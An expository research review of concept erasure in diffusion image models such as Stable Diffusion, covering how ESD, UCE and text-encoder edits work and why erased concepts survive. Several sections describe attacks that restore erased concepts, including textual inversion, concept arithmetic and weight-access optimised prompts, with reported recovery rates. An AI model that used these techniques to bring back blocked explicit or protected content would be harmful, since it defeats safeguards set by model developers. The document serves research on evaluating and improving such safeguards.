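# Concepts that survive erasure in diffusion models, and what their survival shows

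## How image models represent a concept and how erasure edits them

Concept erasure means editing a trained image model so that it no longer generates a chosen concept but keeps its other abilities. The concept can be an object such as a church or a garbage truck, a painter's style such as Van Gogh's, a fictional character, or a kind of content such as nudity. Most work on erasure concerns diffusion models, particularly Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose weights anyone can download. Diffusion models produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step.

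That openness is the main reason for editing weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that the first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter against explicit images, which anyone with the code could switch off. For version 2.0, the developers filtered the training data and retrained the model from scratch, which took 150,000 GPU-hours, but the new model still generated explicit images. Gandikota and colleagues proposed editing the finished model instead. Their edit needs only the name of the concept, and they claimed that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

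Later work has cast doubt on that claim. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reviews studies that brought erased concepts back, and concludes that many methods leave traces behind. Such a trace, called a residual representation, is anything in the edited model that still encodes the target concept or can still produce it. To judge whether a test found a residual representation or introduced the concept itself, one needs to know how the original model turns a word into a picture.

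### From a prompt to a picture

*The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that turn a prompt such as "a photo of a church" into a text encoding. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and assigns each an ID number. Each ID selects one vector, the token embedding, from a table. The embedding for "church" is the same in every prompt. A transformer network taken from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, then processes the whole sequence. Its output is the text encoding, in which the vector at the position of "church" also depends on the words before it, so it differs between "a photo of a church" and "a sketch of a ruined church".

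Stable Diffusion generates a picture by removing noise from a compressed array, called the latent, instead of from pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computation. An image encoder produces latents from training images, and an image decoder turns latents back into images. To generate a picture, the sampler starts with a random latent, and the denoiser, a U-Net, predicts the noise in it. The sampler removes part of that noise and repeats the procedure, often for about fifty steps. The decoder then converts the clean latent into a picture.

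The prompt reaches the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Each of them computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad K=W_K c,\quad V=W_V c .$$

Here $c$ is the text encoding, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are weight matrices that turn it into keys $K$ and values $V$. The queries $Q$ come from the partly denoised image, one for each location, and $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each location matches each token, and the softmax turns the scores for a location into weights that add up to one. Each location then receives the sum of the values, weighted this way. The key of "church" therefore influences where in the image the word acts, and its value determines what the word contributes there.

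All of this depends on weights that training has set by a single criterion, the accuracy of the noise prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,t,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\right\|_2^2\right], \qquad z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

In this formula, $z$ is the latent of a training image and $c$ is the encoding of its caption. Training picks a timestep $t$ and random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, then mixes the noise into the latent to get $z_t$. The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains at that step. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, predicts the noise, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared error of the prediction, averaged ($\mathbb{E}$) over images, timesteps and noise. No term in the loss refers to churches. The weights come to encode whatever helps the denoiser remove noise from captioned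 photographs of churches, but the loss doesn't specify where in the weights this information is stored.

One more device matters, because the best-known erasure method turns it upside down. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a denoiser with the label left out at random, so that the same network could predict noise with a condition and without one. In a text-to-image model the condition is the prompt. At generation time the sampler combines the two predictions:

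$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right].$$

The first term is the prediction without a prompt, and the bracket is the difference the prompt makes, weighted by the guidance scale $s$. At $s=1$ the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect; Gandikota and colleagues used 7.5 for some of their image-quality tests. (Ho and Salimans write the scale as $1+w$.) The bracket is about the closest we can get to seeing what the denoiser has learned about "church" at a given step. When Gandikota and colleagues amplified such differences and passed them through the image decoder, recognisable styles and attributes appeared.

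They also compared two similar pictures of a car, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, but self-attention, through which parts of the image exchange information, contributed to the car's features in both cases. The model thus supports a concept in at least two ways, through the link from the word to the image and through visual knowledge of the concept, and an edit can damage one without damaging the other.

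### What the main families of methods change

The method of Gandikota and colleagues goes by the name of Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. Its starting point is a distribution of images in which anything resembling the target concept has become less probable:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}} .$$

$P_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ under the original model, $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ counts as an instance of the concept $c$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule and a standard link between gradients of log probability and noise predictions convert this aim into a training target for the edited model:

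$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right].$$

This is the guidance formula with $-\eta$ in place of $s$, hence the name negative guidance. In each training step, the edited model, prompted with "church", denoises a latent part of the way. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise at that point twice, once with the prompt and once without. The optimiser moves the edited model's prompted prediction towards the combination on the right, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the objective as a squared error between the two. The procedure needs no photographs of churches, because the training signal comes from the original model's representation of the concept. The objective has no term for predictions under other prompts, or for latents that the edited model does not reach on its own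 path. The edit may well affect those cases too, because the same weights produce all the predictions, but the objective does not require it.

How much erasing one concept affects others depends on which weights the method changes. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u fine-tunes only the rest of the denoiser. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-x, the model stopped producing his style for prompts that named him, and other painters' styles hardly changed. ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from images in other artists' styles. They therefore recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for content that should disappear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

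Unified Concept Editing (UCE) requires no training. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues solve a least-squares problem for new cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, so that the text encoding of an artist's name yields the keys and values that a neutral word like "art" had before the edit. The text encoder and the rest of the denoiser keep their old weights. The edit takes less than a minute and can cover many concepts at once. Image quality and the match between prompt and picture stayed close to the original model's when 100 artists were erased, but collapsed at 500. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that the same procedure applies to any architecture in which cross-attention uses linear projections.

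Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, group existing methods similarly. Output-based methods such as ESD train on the denoiser's predictions, while attention-based methods such as UCE edit the projections and need no noisy images. They argue that both usually represent the whole concept with only one or a few words. But a prompt can also describe a president by office instead of name, or a banana as a yellow fruit that monkeys love. An edit fitted to the keyword may miss such descriptions.

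Gradient ascent is a blunter method. Ordinary training lowers the noise-prediction error on a set of images, which, if the noise levels are weighted suitably, raises a lower bound on their likelihood. Gradient ascent reverses this process on images of the target concept, so the model becomes worse at producing them. A related method first fine-tunes the denoiser towards the concept. The resulting change in the weights is called a task vector, and the method moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

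Other researchers use attacks as part of the edit. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) first searches for inputs that bring the target concept back, then erases the concept in a single round of fine-tuning that takes those inputs into account and steers the model towards a substitute concept. A few methods leave the denoiser unchanged. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024), for instance, updates layers of the text encoder, which changes the text representation that the denoiser receives.

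These methods matter here because researchers have examined them more closely than their successors, even though none is the state of the art in late 2026. New papers also still use them as baselines. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) includes ESD, UCE and STEREO among its eight baselines, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) includes ESD-x and UCE.

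### The usual test of success

The standard test is to give the edited model ordinary prompts for the target concept and count how often a classifier finds it in the images, then do the same for other concepts, which should survive. Gandikota and colleagues established this test with ten ESD-u models, each with one everyday object class erased. They generated 500 images per class from the prompt "an image of a [class name]" and used an image classifier to identify the main object. On average, the classifier found the erased class in 12.6% of images, compared with 78.2% for the original model, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2%.

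Results varied widely between classes. The figure for garbage trucks fell from 85.4% to 10.4%, but erasing them also lowered the figure for the other nine classes from 77.4% to 51.5%. The figure for churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%. In the church pictures that Gandikota and colleagues show, the edit removed the crosses but left the buildings. To test the erasure of artistic styles, they asked thirteen people to rate, on a scale of one to five, how confident they were that a picture came from the same artist as five genuine works. Imitations by the original model scored 3.21 on average and those by ESD-x models 1.12, which is a large gap, though the panel was small.

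In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) used the test to compare several families of methods on ten objects and three painters' styles. Their averages for five of the methods were as follows.

| Method | How the edit works | Target found, ordinary prompts | Unrelated concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | New cross-attention matrices in closed form | 4.4% | 75.0% |
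| ESD-x | Negative guidance, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | Negative guidance, rest of the denoiser | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| Gradient ascent | Lower likelihood of the concept's images | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | Fine-tuning against searched-for inputs | 0.0% | 52.8% |

The ESD-u figure is much lower than the 12.6% reported in the original paper, but the two studies used different lists of concepts, so the figures are not directly comparable. Every method in the table comfortably passes the first half of the test, and the visible differences are in how much each method damages everything else.

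A model that no longer draws a dog when prompted for one may still retain the visual knowledge needed to draw it. After erasure, such a prompt typically produces some other coherent picture. Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model also produces a coherent picture from a string of random letters, so a substitute image is consistent with the model having lost the concept. It is also consistent with an edit that redirected the word and left the visual knowledge intact. Lu and colleagues call these two possibilities destruction-based removal and guidance-based avoidance, and add that real methods do not always fit just one category. Ordinary prompts cannot distinguish between them because they all rely on the link between word and image that the edit has blocked.

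### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Saying that a concept "survives" erasure can mean at least three things. It can mean that the edited model still contains information about the concept, which a suitable detector could read from the activations or weights. It can mean that the model can use this information to generate the concept, given the right input or some disturbance of the sampling. Or it can mean that an ordinary user would come across the concept while typing ordinary prompts.

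In practice, a model can have one of these without the others. ESD and UCE do not change the text encoder, so its encoding of "a photo of a church" still contains information about churches, even if the denoiser can no longer depict one. Detecting that information therefore does not show that the model can generate a church. A researcher may also find a vector that makes an edited model produce churches, although no sequence of words yields that vector. The model can then generate churches, but a user of a website that accepts only text could not obtain that result.

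A company that serves the edited model behind a text box may care mostly about what its users see. Gandikota and colleagues had the more ambitious goal of making the weights themselves safe to release. Anyone who has the weights can feed in vectors instead of words, interrupt the sampler or train the model further, so safety then depends on what the model can generate under any such treatment. The 2023 evidence consisted mainly of images from text prompts, which supported a claim about what users would see, but the paper used it to draw a conclusion about the model itself.

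### Information that the probe brings with it

A probe is any test that looks for the target concept in an edited model. The recovery rate is the share of test images in which a detector finds the concept after the probe has been applied. Some probes contain a good deal of information about the concept, so a high recovery rate alone doesn't show that the concept was in the edited model all along. That also depends on how much the probe contributed.

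The clearest example, textual inversion, comes from outside the erasure literature. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *An Image is Worth One Word* to make a text-to-image model depict a specific object that someone owns, such as a teapot with an unusual colour pattern. They took three to five photographs of the object and invented a word for it. Then they searched for the token embedding for that word that best allowed the model to reconstruct the photographs from prompts like "a photo of [invented word]". The search minimised the ordinary noise-prediction loss and kept all the model's weights frozen. Afterwards the invented word worked much like any other, and the model could place the object in new scenes or render it in new styles.

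The details specific to the teapot came from the photographs, through the learned vector. They probably did not come from a hidden memory that the new word uncovered, since the model is unlikely to have seen that teapot in training. This is supplied information, meaning knowledge of the target concept that the probe itself brings in. But a single vector was enough only because the model could already depict pottery, handles, glaze and colour.

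Suppose someone erases "church" from a model, learns a new embedding from photographs of churches, and gets churches back. The new embedding may provide another route to a representation of churches that the edit left intact. Or it may combine towers, gables and pointed windows, which no one tried to remove, into something church-like. The pictures could look the same in both cases. The problem extends beyond textual inversion. Chen and colleagues observe that existing attacks generally need either images of the target concept or access to the original model, and both can introduce knowledge from outside the erased model.

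Lu and colleagues found the target in 3.6% of images from ESD-x models with ordinary prompts, and in 65.9% with embeddings learned by textual inversion. For gradient ascent, the figure was 0.6% in both cases. If a few photographs were enough to teach any model a concept, textual inversion should have raised the gradient ascent figure too, so the contrast suggests that ESD-x left something in place that gradient ascent had damaged. But gradient ascent also did far more harm to unrelated concepts. The classifier still recognised 52.2% of them, against 71.3% for ESD-x. A more heavily damaged model is also less able to use the information that textual inversion supplies, so the failure to recover a church may partly reflect damage that wasn't specific to churches.

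## What the mathematics of an edit leaves unchanged

Part of what survives an edit can be worked out without running a probe. Every method changes some weights and leaves the others exactly as they were, and where the change has a closed formula, the formula also identifies the inputs it doesn't affect. Supplied information can't distort these results, because the analysis doesn't feed the model photographs of churches or activations from the original model. The results show what the edited model could do with a suitable input, whether or not any prompt produces that input.

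### Where a concept can survive

ESD-x and UCE edit cross-attention. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, each with a key matrix and a value matrix, so an edit to all the keys and values changes 32 matrices (*What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?*, 2026). The text encoder runs before these layers and still encodes "a photo of a church" exactly as it did before the edit. The self-attention layers also keep their weights, and these layers contributed to the features of a car even when the prompt did not contain the word "car". ESD-u instead leaves cross-attention unchanged and edits the denoiser layers that process its output, so the encoding of "church" still produces the same keys and values as before.

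Edits to the text encoder leave the denoiser unchanged. In an early example, Fuchi and Takagi's *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* trains the encoder on four pictures of the target concept with the usual loss reversed, which makes its encodings less useful for removing noise from those pictures. Training stops after a few passes to limit the damage. With "Eiffel Tower" erased, the model drew a different tower, and with "Snoopy" erased it drew a dog. The denoiser could still have drawn the Eiffel Tower from the old encoding, because none of its weights had changed.

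*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach with a more elaborate training signal. For each prompt that contains the target, a language model writes five matching prompts without it. A small network learns to distinguish the two groups by their token vectors, and the text encoder learns to prevent this. A second loss keeps the encodings of the neutral prompts close to the originals. Training takes about five seconds.

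Their analysis shows clearly what such an edit can and can't do. Let $G$ be everything after the text encoder, $z$ a text encoding, and $\phi$ a detector that returns 1 if a picture contains a church and 0 otherwise. Then

$$h^*(z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(G(z))\right]$$

is the probability that $z$ leads to a church, averaged over the sampling noise. Since $G$ stays fixed, $h^*$ is the same function before and after the edit. The old encoding of "a photo of a church" would still give a church as often as it ever did, and the edit works by making the encoder output something else. Farashah and colleagues then prove a bound:

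$$R_{\text{church}}\;\le\;R_{\text{neutral}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal H}.$$

$R_{\text{church}}$ and $R_{\text{neutral}}$ are the rates at which prompts about churches and neutral prompts produce churches, and $d_{\mathcal H}$ measures how well the best classifier from a suitable family can separate the two groups' encodings. If no classifier in that family can separate them, prompts about churches produce churches no more often than neutral ones do. But this result is an average over a distribution of prompts, so it doesn't limit what a prompt from outside that distribution can do, or what vectors that someone feeds to the denoiser directly can do.

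Farashah and colleagues found that the edit made the two groups harder to separate in every transformer layer of the encoder, most of all in the final ones. The token embeddings stayed frozen, so the word enters the edited encoder as the same vector as before. They also moved encoders edited for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into another image model, FLUX.1-dev, where attack prompts then succeeded less often without further training. The erasure is evidently in the encoder and can move with it to other models, so putting the old encoder back would completely restore the original model.

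| Part that the edit changes | Examples | What stays exactly the same | Where the concept can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | ESD-x, UCE | Text encoder, rest of the denoiser | Text encoding; visual knowledge in the other layers; inputs that the edit barely affects |
| Denoiser except cross-attention | ESD-u | Text encoder, cross-attention | Text encoding, keys and values; predictions that training did not cover |
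| Whole denoiser | Task vector | Text encoder | Text encoding; anything in the denoiser that the change of weights did not reach |
| Text encoder | Few-shot unlearning, TEA | Whole denoiser, token embeddings | All the visual knowledge in the denoiser |

### What UCE does to one matrix

The table says nothing about how much of a concept survives inside the weights that a method does change. UCE permits an exact answer, because Gandikota and colleagues published its solution as a formula. Take the simplest case, with one text encoding $c$ to erase, say that of "church". Let $W$ be one of the key or value matrices before the edit, $W'$ the same matrix afterwards, and $v^*$ the output that $c$ should have from now on. UCE minimises

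$$\left\|W'c-v^*\right\|^2+\sum_j\left\|W'c_j-Wc_j\right\|^2,$$

where the $c_j$ are encodings whose outputs should stay as they are. Write $C_0=\sum_j c_jc_j^{\top}$ for the preservation matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W'\left(C_0+cc^{\top}\right)=WC_0+v^*c^{\top}=W\left(C_0+cc^{\top}\right)+\left(v^*-Wc\right)c^{\top},$$

and multiplying by the inverse on the right gives

$$W'=W+\left(v^*-Wc\right)c^{\top}\left(C_0+cc^{\top}\right)^{-1}.$$

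This follows from UCE's published formula, and the paper's appendix derives the equivalent expression for many concepts at once. The derivation below assumes that $C_0$ has an inverse. Gandikota and colleagues ensure this by adding every coordinate direction to the list of things to preserve, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) includes the safeguard in the objective as a third term.

The added term is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a rank-one change. A standard identity for such changes, the Sherman–Morrison formula, shows what happens to any other input $x$:

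$$W'x=Wx+\frac{c^{\top}C_0^{-1}x}{1+c^{\top}C_0^{-1}c}\,\left(v^*-Wc\right).$$

The edit can move an output only along the direction $v^*-Wc$, and the fraction determines how far. The output does not change when $c^{\top}C_0^{-1}x=0$. Text encodings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 components, so the inputs whose outputs stay the same form a 767-dimensional space.

In a two-dimensional example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that outputs equal inputs before the edit, and let $v^*=0$, $C_0=0.1I$ and $c=(1,0)$. This $C_0$ corresponds to TIME, an earlier editing method that UCE generalises. TIME protects all directions equally, with a weight that *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* gives as 0.1. The edited matrix is diagonal, with entries 1/11 and 1, and it shrinks the erased encoding to (0.09, 0). A related word at (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.055, 0.8), so it loses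 nearly all of what it shared with the erased word, while its second component is unchanged.

Adding the related word to the preserve list changes the outcome:

| Input | Before the edit | After, with $C_0=0.1I$ | After, with the related word also preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased word | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | (0.13, 0) |
| Related word | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.055, 0.8) | (0.53, 0.8) |

The related word now also keeps most of its first component, and the erased word keeps slightly more than before. A preserve list that protects cathedrals and chapels will therefore also protect much of what they share with churches. *HOSE* (2026) starts from this protection, allowing only updates orthogonal to the concepts to be preserved. The edit, by design, cannot change any part of a church that lies in the space those concepts span.

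A rank-one change in each matrix is enough to pass the usual test. When Gandikota and colleagues erased one object class at a time, without a preserve list, the classifier's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 8.4% for churches and from 85.4% to 14.8% for garbage trucks. The average for the other classes rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. *CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) reported a worse result for UCE on the same ten classes, with the other classes falling from 90.5% to 72.6%. The two studies' settings were not identical, and real text encodings need not lie entirely in the space that the edit leaves unchanged, so some damage to other concepts is to be expected. This damage accumulates as more concepts are erased. Erasing $m$ encodings changes each matrix by a rank of up to $m$, which may be part of why UCE's image quality collapsed at 500 artists, when the change could involve 500 of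 the 768 dimensions.

The same formula has a more far-reaching consequence. UCE normally sets the target to $v^*=Wc_*$, the old output for a replacement such as "art". Substituting this into the solution lets $W$ factor out:

$$W'=WA,\qquad A=\left(C_0+c_*c^{\top}\right)\left(C_0+cc^{\top}\right)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $A$ contains only text encodings, so it is the same for all 32 matrices. A model edited with UCE is therefore mathematically identical to the original model with one extra step, in which $A$ multiplies the text encoding before it reaches the denoiser. Unless $A$ is singular, some input makes the edited model behave exactly as the original did when prompted with "church". In the two-dimensional example, that input is (11, 0), which the edited matrix maps to (1, 0).

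This establishes whether the denoiser still has the ability, but gives little information about who could use it. There may be no sequence of words for which the text encoder produces the required encoding. Someone who calculated the encoding would need to know $A$, and therefore what the editor erased and preserved, which is a form of supplied information.

Some newer methods also move the information about a concept without removing it. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) moves a whole subspace of target encodings at once, which should cover more phrasings than moving a single vector. But it uses an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection), which cannot make two different outputs the same, so the information about the concept is preserved.

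### Rebuilding a concept from its parts

A more general reason to expect a residue has to do with how prompts combine. Suppose that two conditions $a$ and $b$, such as "church" and "at night", are independent of each other once the image is given. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(x\mid a,b)\;\propto\;P(x)\,P(a\mid x)\,P(b\mid x).$$

Products of probabilities become sums of noise predictions. If $g(a)$ is the difference that condition $a$ makes to the denoiser's prediction, the bracket in the guidance formula, then

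$$g(a,b)\approx g(a)+g(b).$$

Petsiuk and Saenko's *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models* (2024) applies this reasoning to erasure. An edit typically changes $g(a)$ for the bare name of the concept. If it leaves $g(b)$ and $g(a,b)$ roughly unchanged, subtracting $g(b)$ from $g(a,b)$ still gives the old value of $g(a)$. To remove the concept permanently, an edit would have to change every combination that includes it, and there are too many to list.

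If the prediction without a prompt stays the same, ESD's training target sets the difference between the edited model's predictions with and without the erased prompt to $-\eta\,g(a)$, which points in exactly the opposite direction to the original difference. A network that met this target perfectly would have to compute the direction towards churches in order to move away from it. Training only approximates the target, so this doesn't show that ESD models keep the direction intact, but nothing in the objective rewards losing it.

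The argument also extends from prompts to visual parts. Erasing churches leaves towers, gables, pointed windows, graveyards and cathedrals, and erasing Van Gogh leaves thick brushstrokes, cypresses and other Post-Impressionists. A model that can combine these may well produce an image that a classifier labels as the target. Diffusion models combine what they know in new ways. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) examined models trained on a synthetic task with simple objects that differ in shape, colour and size. During training, the models learned to draw combinations missing from the training set, first those that differed from a familiar combination in one attribute and later those that differed in two.

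That experiment also weakens the case for calling a rebuilt church a failure of erasure. A model that draws a small blue triangle without having seen one in training is combining what it learned about smallness, blueness and triangles. If a model with no church pictures in its training data could likewise put a church together from towers and gables, then a perfectly erased model could too, and an edited model's doing so would not show that erasure failed. The fair comparison is with a model trained from scratch without the concept, and Fuchi and Takagi argue that all erasure experiments should use such a model as the reference instead of the original. They could not afford to train one, and the training data for CLIP are not public.

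Without that comparison, the best clue is probably how specific the result is. A generic stone building with a steeple can be explained as a combination of parts. A recognisable *Starry Night*, with its stars and cypress in the right places, is much harder to explain that way. A rebuilt garbage truck falls somewhere between the two, since a truck with a large closed container and a loading hatch is more or less what the words mean. The distinction matters for the claim that the edited model still *stores* the concept, but it doesn't matter much to a company that has promised never to show a certain image, because the image is unwelcome wherever it came from.

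A more basic problem is that no one has defined where a concept ends. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase Edvard Munch's, and vice versa. They leave the question open and add that current methods can't control erasure that precisely.

Zhao and colleagues do offer a boundary for the concept being erased. They split the difference that a prompt makes to the denoiser's prediction into four components, according to whether each changes with the starting noise and with the text. They remove only the component that changes with the text but stays stable across starting noises, which they treat as the critical one. On the ten object classes, the target's score fell from 90.5% to 9.4%, while the other classes kept 87.8%, the best preservation in their comparison. But the method searches for the smallest change that stops a classifier from giving the target as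 its top answer. The classifier therefore sets the boundary of "church", for example, and the method by design leaves in the model anything it doesn't need to remove to change that answer.

### Damage to related concepts

An edit could remove a whole concept and nothing else if concepts had clean boundaries. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how far current methods fall short of that. They grouped 79 everyday objects into 11 broader categories, such as vehicles and furniture, and combined each object with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car". They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, generated four images per prompt and used four automatic verifiers to check what the images contained. Erasing "car" was supposed to remove red cars and small cars too, but leave buses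 alone.

None of the methods came close to erasing the target completely. One verifier, based on CLIP, detected the target in 92.7% of the relevant images from the original model, 30.0% from UCE, 32.8% from ESD and 23.1% from the most thorough method. The other three verifiers gave similar figures. UCE's rate with ordinary prompts in the study by Lu and colleagues was 4.4%, although the concepts were different. Accuracy on the concepts that should have survived fell from 92.2% to 66.9% for UCE and 53.9% for ESD, with larger drops for concepts closer to the erased one.

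The edits were both too narrow and too broad. Models that no longer drew a "bird" still drew a "red bird", and erasing "red car" damaged images of red buses. Erasing a whole category worked worst. In six of the categories, members still appeared in more than 80% of cases after the category was erased, as "car" did after the removal of "vehicle". Saha and colleagues also found that attributes of the erased object appeared on other objects more often than before. After "couch" was erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

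The formula makes this pattern less surprising, at least for UCE. How far an edit moves a word's output depends on one number, the fraction in the formula for $W'x$, which for $C_0=0.1I$ is proportional to the inner product of the word's encoding and the erased one. The inner product measures how similar the encodings are, not whether one thing is a kind of the other, so a red car and a red bus can be equally close to the erased encoding even though the editor wants to erase only the car. A longer preserve list limits the damage both to the items on it and to others. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists, preserving more of the remaining artists also reduced the changes to those on neither list. But this wider protection also depends on similarity, so a list that includes red buses will probably protect red cars from erasure to some extent.

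Whether a surviving car counts as a failure depends partly on what one expects "erase" to mean. If a category is the sum of its members, an edit that leaves cars intact has failed to erase vehicles. One could also say that the edit had its intended effect, changing the output for "vehicle", and that the mistake is to describe this as removing vehicles from the model. The damage to buses is harder to excuse on either reading.

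### Avoidance and destruction

For a prompt $c$, the model's distribution over images is $P(x\mid c)\propto P(x)\,P(c\mid x)$. The two mechanisms that Lu and colleagues propose change different factors in this expression. Guidance-based avoidance changes $P(c\mid x)$, the link between prompt and image. The prompt "church" no longer steers the model towards churches, but pictures of churches remain as likely as before under other conditions. Destruction-based removal lowers $P(x)$ itself for pictures of churches. The prompt may still steer the model towards them, but they are now improbable, so the model produces a nearby image instead.

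ESD is hard to classify as either destruction or avoidance. It starts from a distribution that makes images of the target less probable whatever the prompt, which amounts to destruction, but avoidance is enough to satisfy its training objective.

Each mechanism predicts a different set of observations.

| What to observe | If the model avoids the concept | If the edit destroyed the concept |
|---|---|---|
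| Optimised inputs, visual cues or disturbed sampling | The concept comes back | The concept stays away |
| Pictures for the erased prompt | Varied, much like pictures without a prompt | The same neighbouring concept again and again |
| Effect of a stronger edit | Output soon changes little | Output keeps moving away from the original concept |
| Other concepts | Little damage | More damage, especially to related ones |

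Lu and colleagues then tested these predictions. Their tests included having edited models finish partly denoised images and adding noise along the sampling path. Such tests prove less when more than one mechanism could produce the same result. Edits to the text encoder help check for this, because they leave the denoiser unchanged and so can only be cases of avoidance.

By that standard, a consistent replacement is weak evidence that a concept was destroyed. The few-shot method replaced Snoopy with a dog and the Eiffel Tower with another tower, the kind of nearby substitute listed in the table for destroyed concepts. Lu and colleagues concede that avoidance can produce consistent alternatives.

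Resistance to optimised prompts does not prove that a concept is gone either. Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods, then attacked the edited models with prompts optimised using full access to the weights. The attack brought back the celebrity in 92% of cases for ESD and 76% for UCE, but only 4% for TEA. The sample was small (50 images per method), so 4% is two images. The TEA model still contained the original denoiser with its weights unchanged, so it retained everything the denoiser had learned about the ten faces.

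## Reading the surviving concept as words and projecting it out

If an edited model can still draw a church, some input must make it do so, and researchers can search for that input directly. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) does this by learning a new token embedding for the erased concept. These embeddings made models generate the concept again, but each is a list of 768 numbers that nobody can read. Chen and colleagues limited the search to mixtures of existing words, so that the words with the largest weights would show what the model still connects with churches. They then deleted the directions they had found and searched again.

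### A search without constraints

Pham and colleagues ran textual inversion on edited models with frozen weights. A made-up word replaces "church" in the prompt, and the search looks for the embedding

$$v_*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}_{z,t,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(v))\right\|_2^2\right].$$

Here $z$ is the latent of a picture of the target, and $c(v)$ is the text encoding of a prompt in which $v$ stands for the made-up word. The pictures came from the web, thirty for each object and six for each style.

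In a model edited with ESD, ordinary prompts produced a church in 0.8% of images, while the learned embedding produced one in 87.4%. With UCE, the embedding raised the rate from 10.0% to 82.2%. For garbage trucks, the rate rose from 0.8% to 57.0% with ESD and from 16.4% to 89.6% with UCE. Three of these four recovery rates exceed the original model's rates with ordinary prompts, which were 79.6% for churches and 83.2% for garbage trucks. Erasing a concept is unlikely to add information about it to the model, so the excess probably comes from fitting the embedding to typical pictures.

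The search does not always succeed. It found no churches when the concept had been erased with Forget-Me-Not, which weakens the attention between the image and the target's name. Pham and colleagues note that models that resist the search can also produce poor images for unrelated prompts, a complication that also arose earlier with gradient ascent.

They also tested whether the example pictures alone were enough to reproduce a concept. They ran textual inversion on an unedited model for four film characters. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in the training data, Gwen Stacy appears rarely, and their search of the data found no pictures of Spider-Man 2099. Textual inversion reproduced Sonic and Miles Morales much better than the other two. They then trained two small models on handwritten digits, one with zeros and one without, and searched each for a zero. The results were worse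 in the model trained without zeros.

Both comparisons rest on sample pictures rather than recovery rates, but they make it unlikely that a few pictures can teach a frozen model whatever they show. However, Spider-Man 2099 has a specific costume that a model can't guess, whereas an edited model may be able to rebuild a church from parts it can still draw. The controls are therefore more informative about fictional characters than about churches or garbage trucks.

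### Building the vector from words

The idea of using words comes from research on unedited models. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, broke concepts down into weighted lists of words, and found, for instance, that Stable Diffusion could draw "a president" as a blend of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Chen and colleagues applied the same formula to edited models:

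$$v_{\text{att}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=g(v_i)\ge 0 .$$

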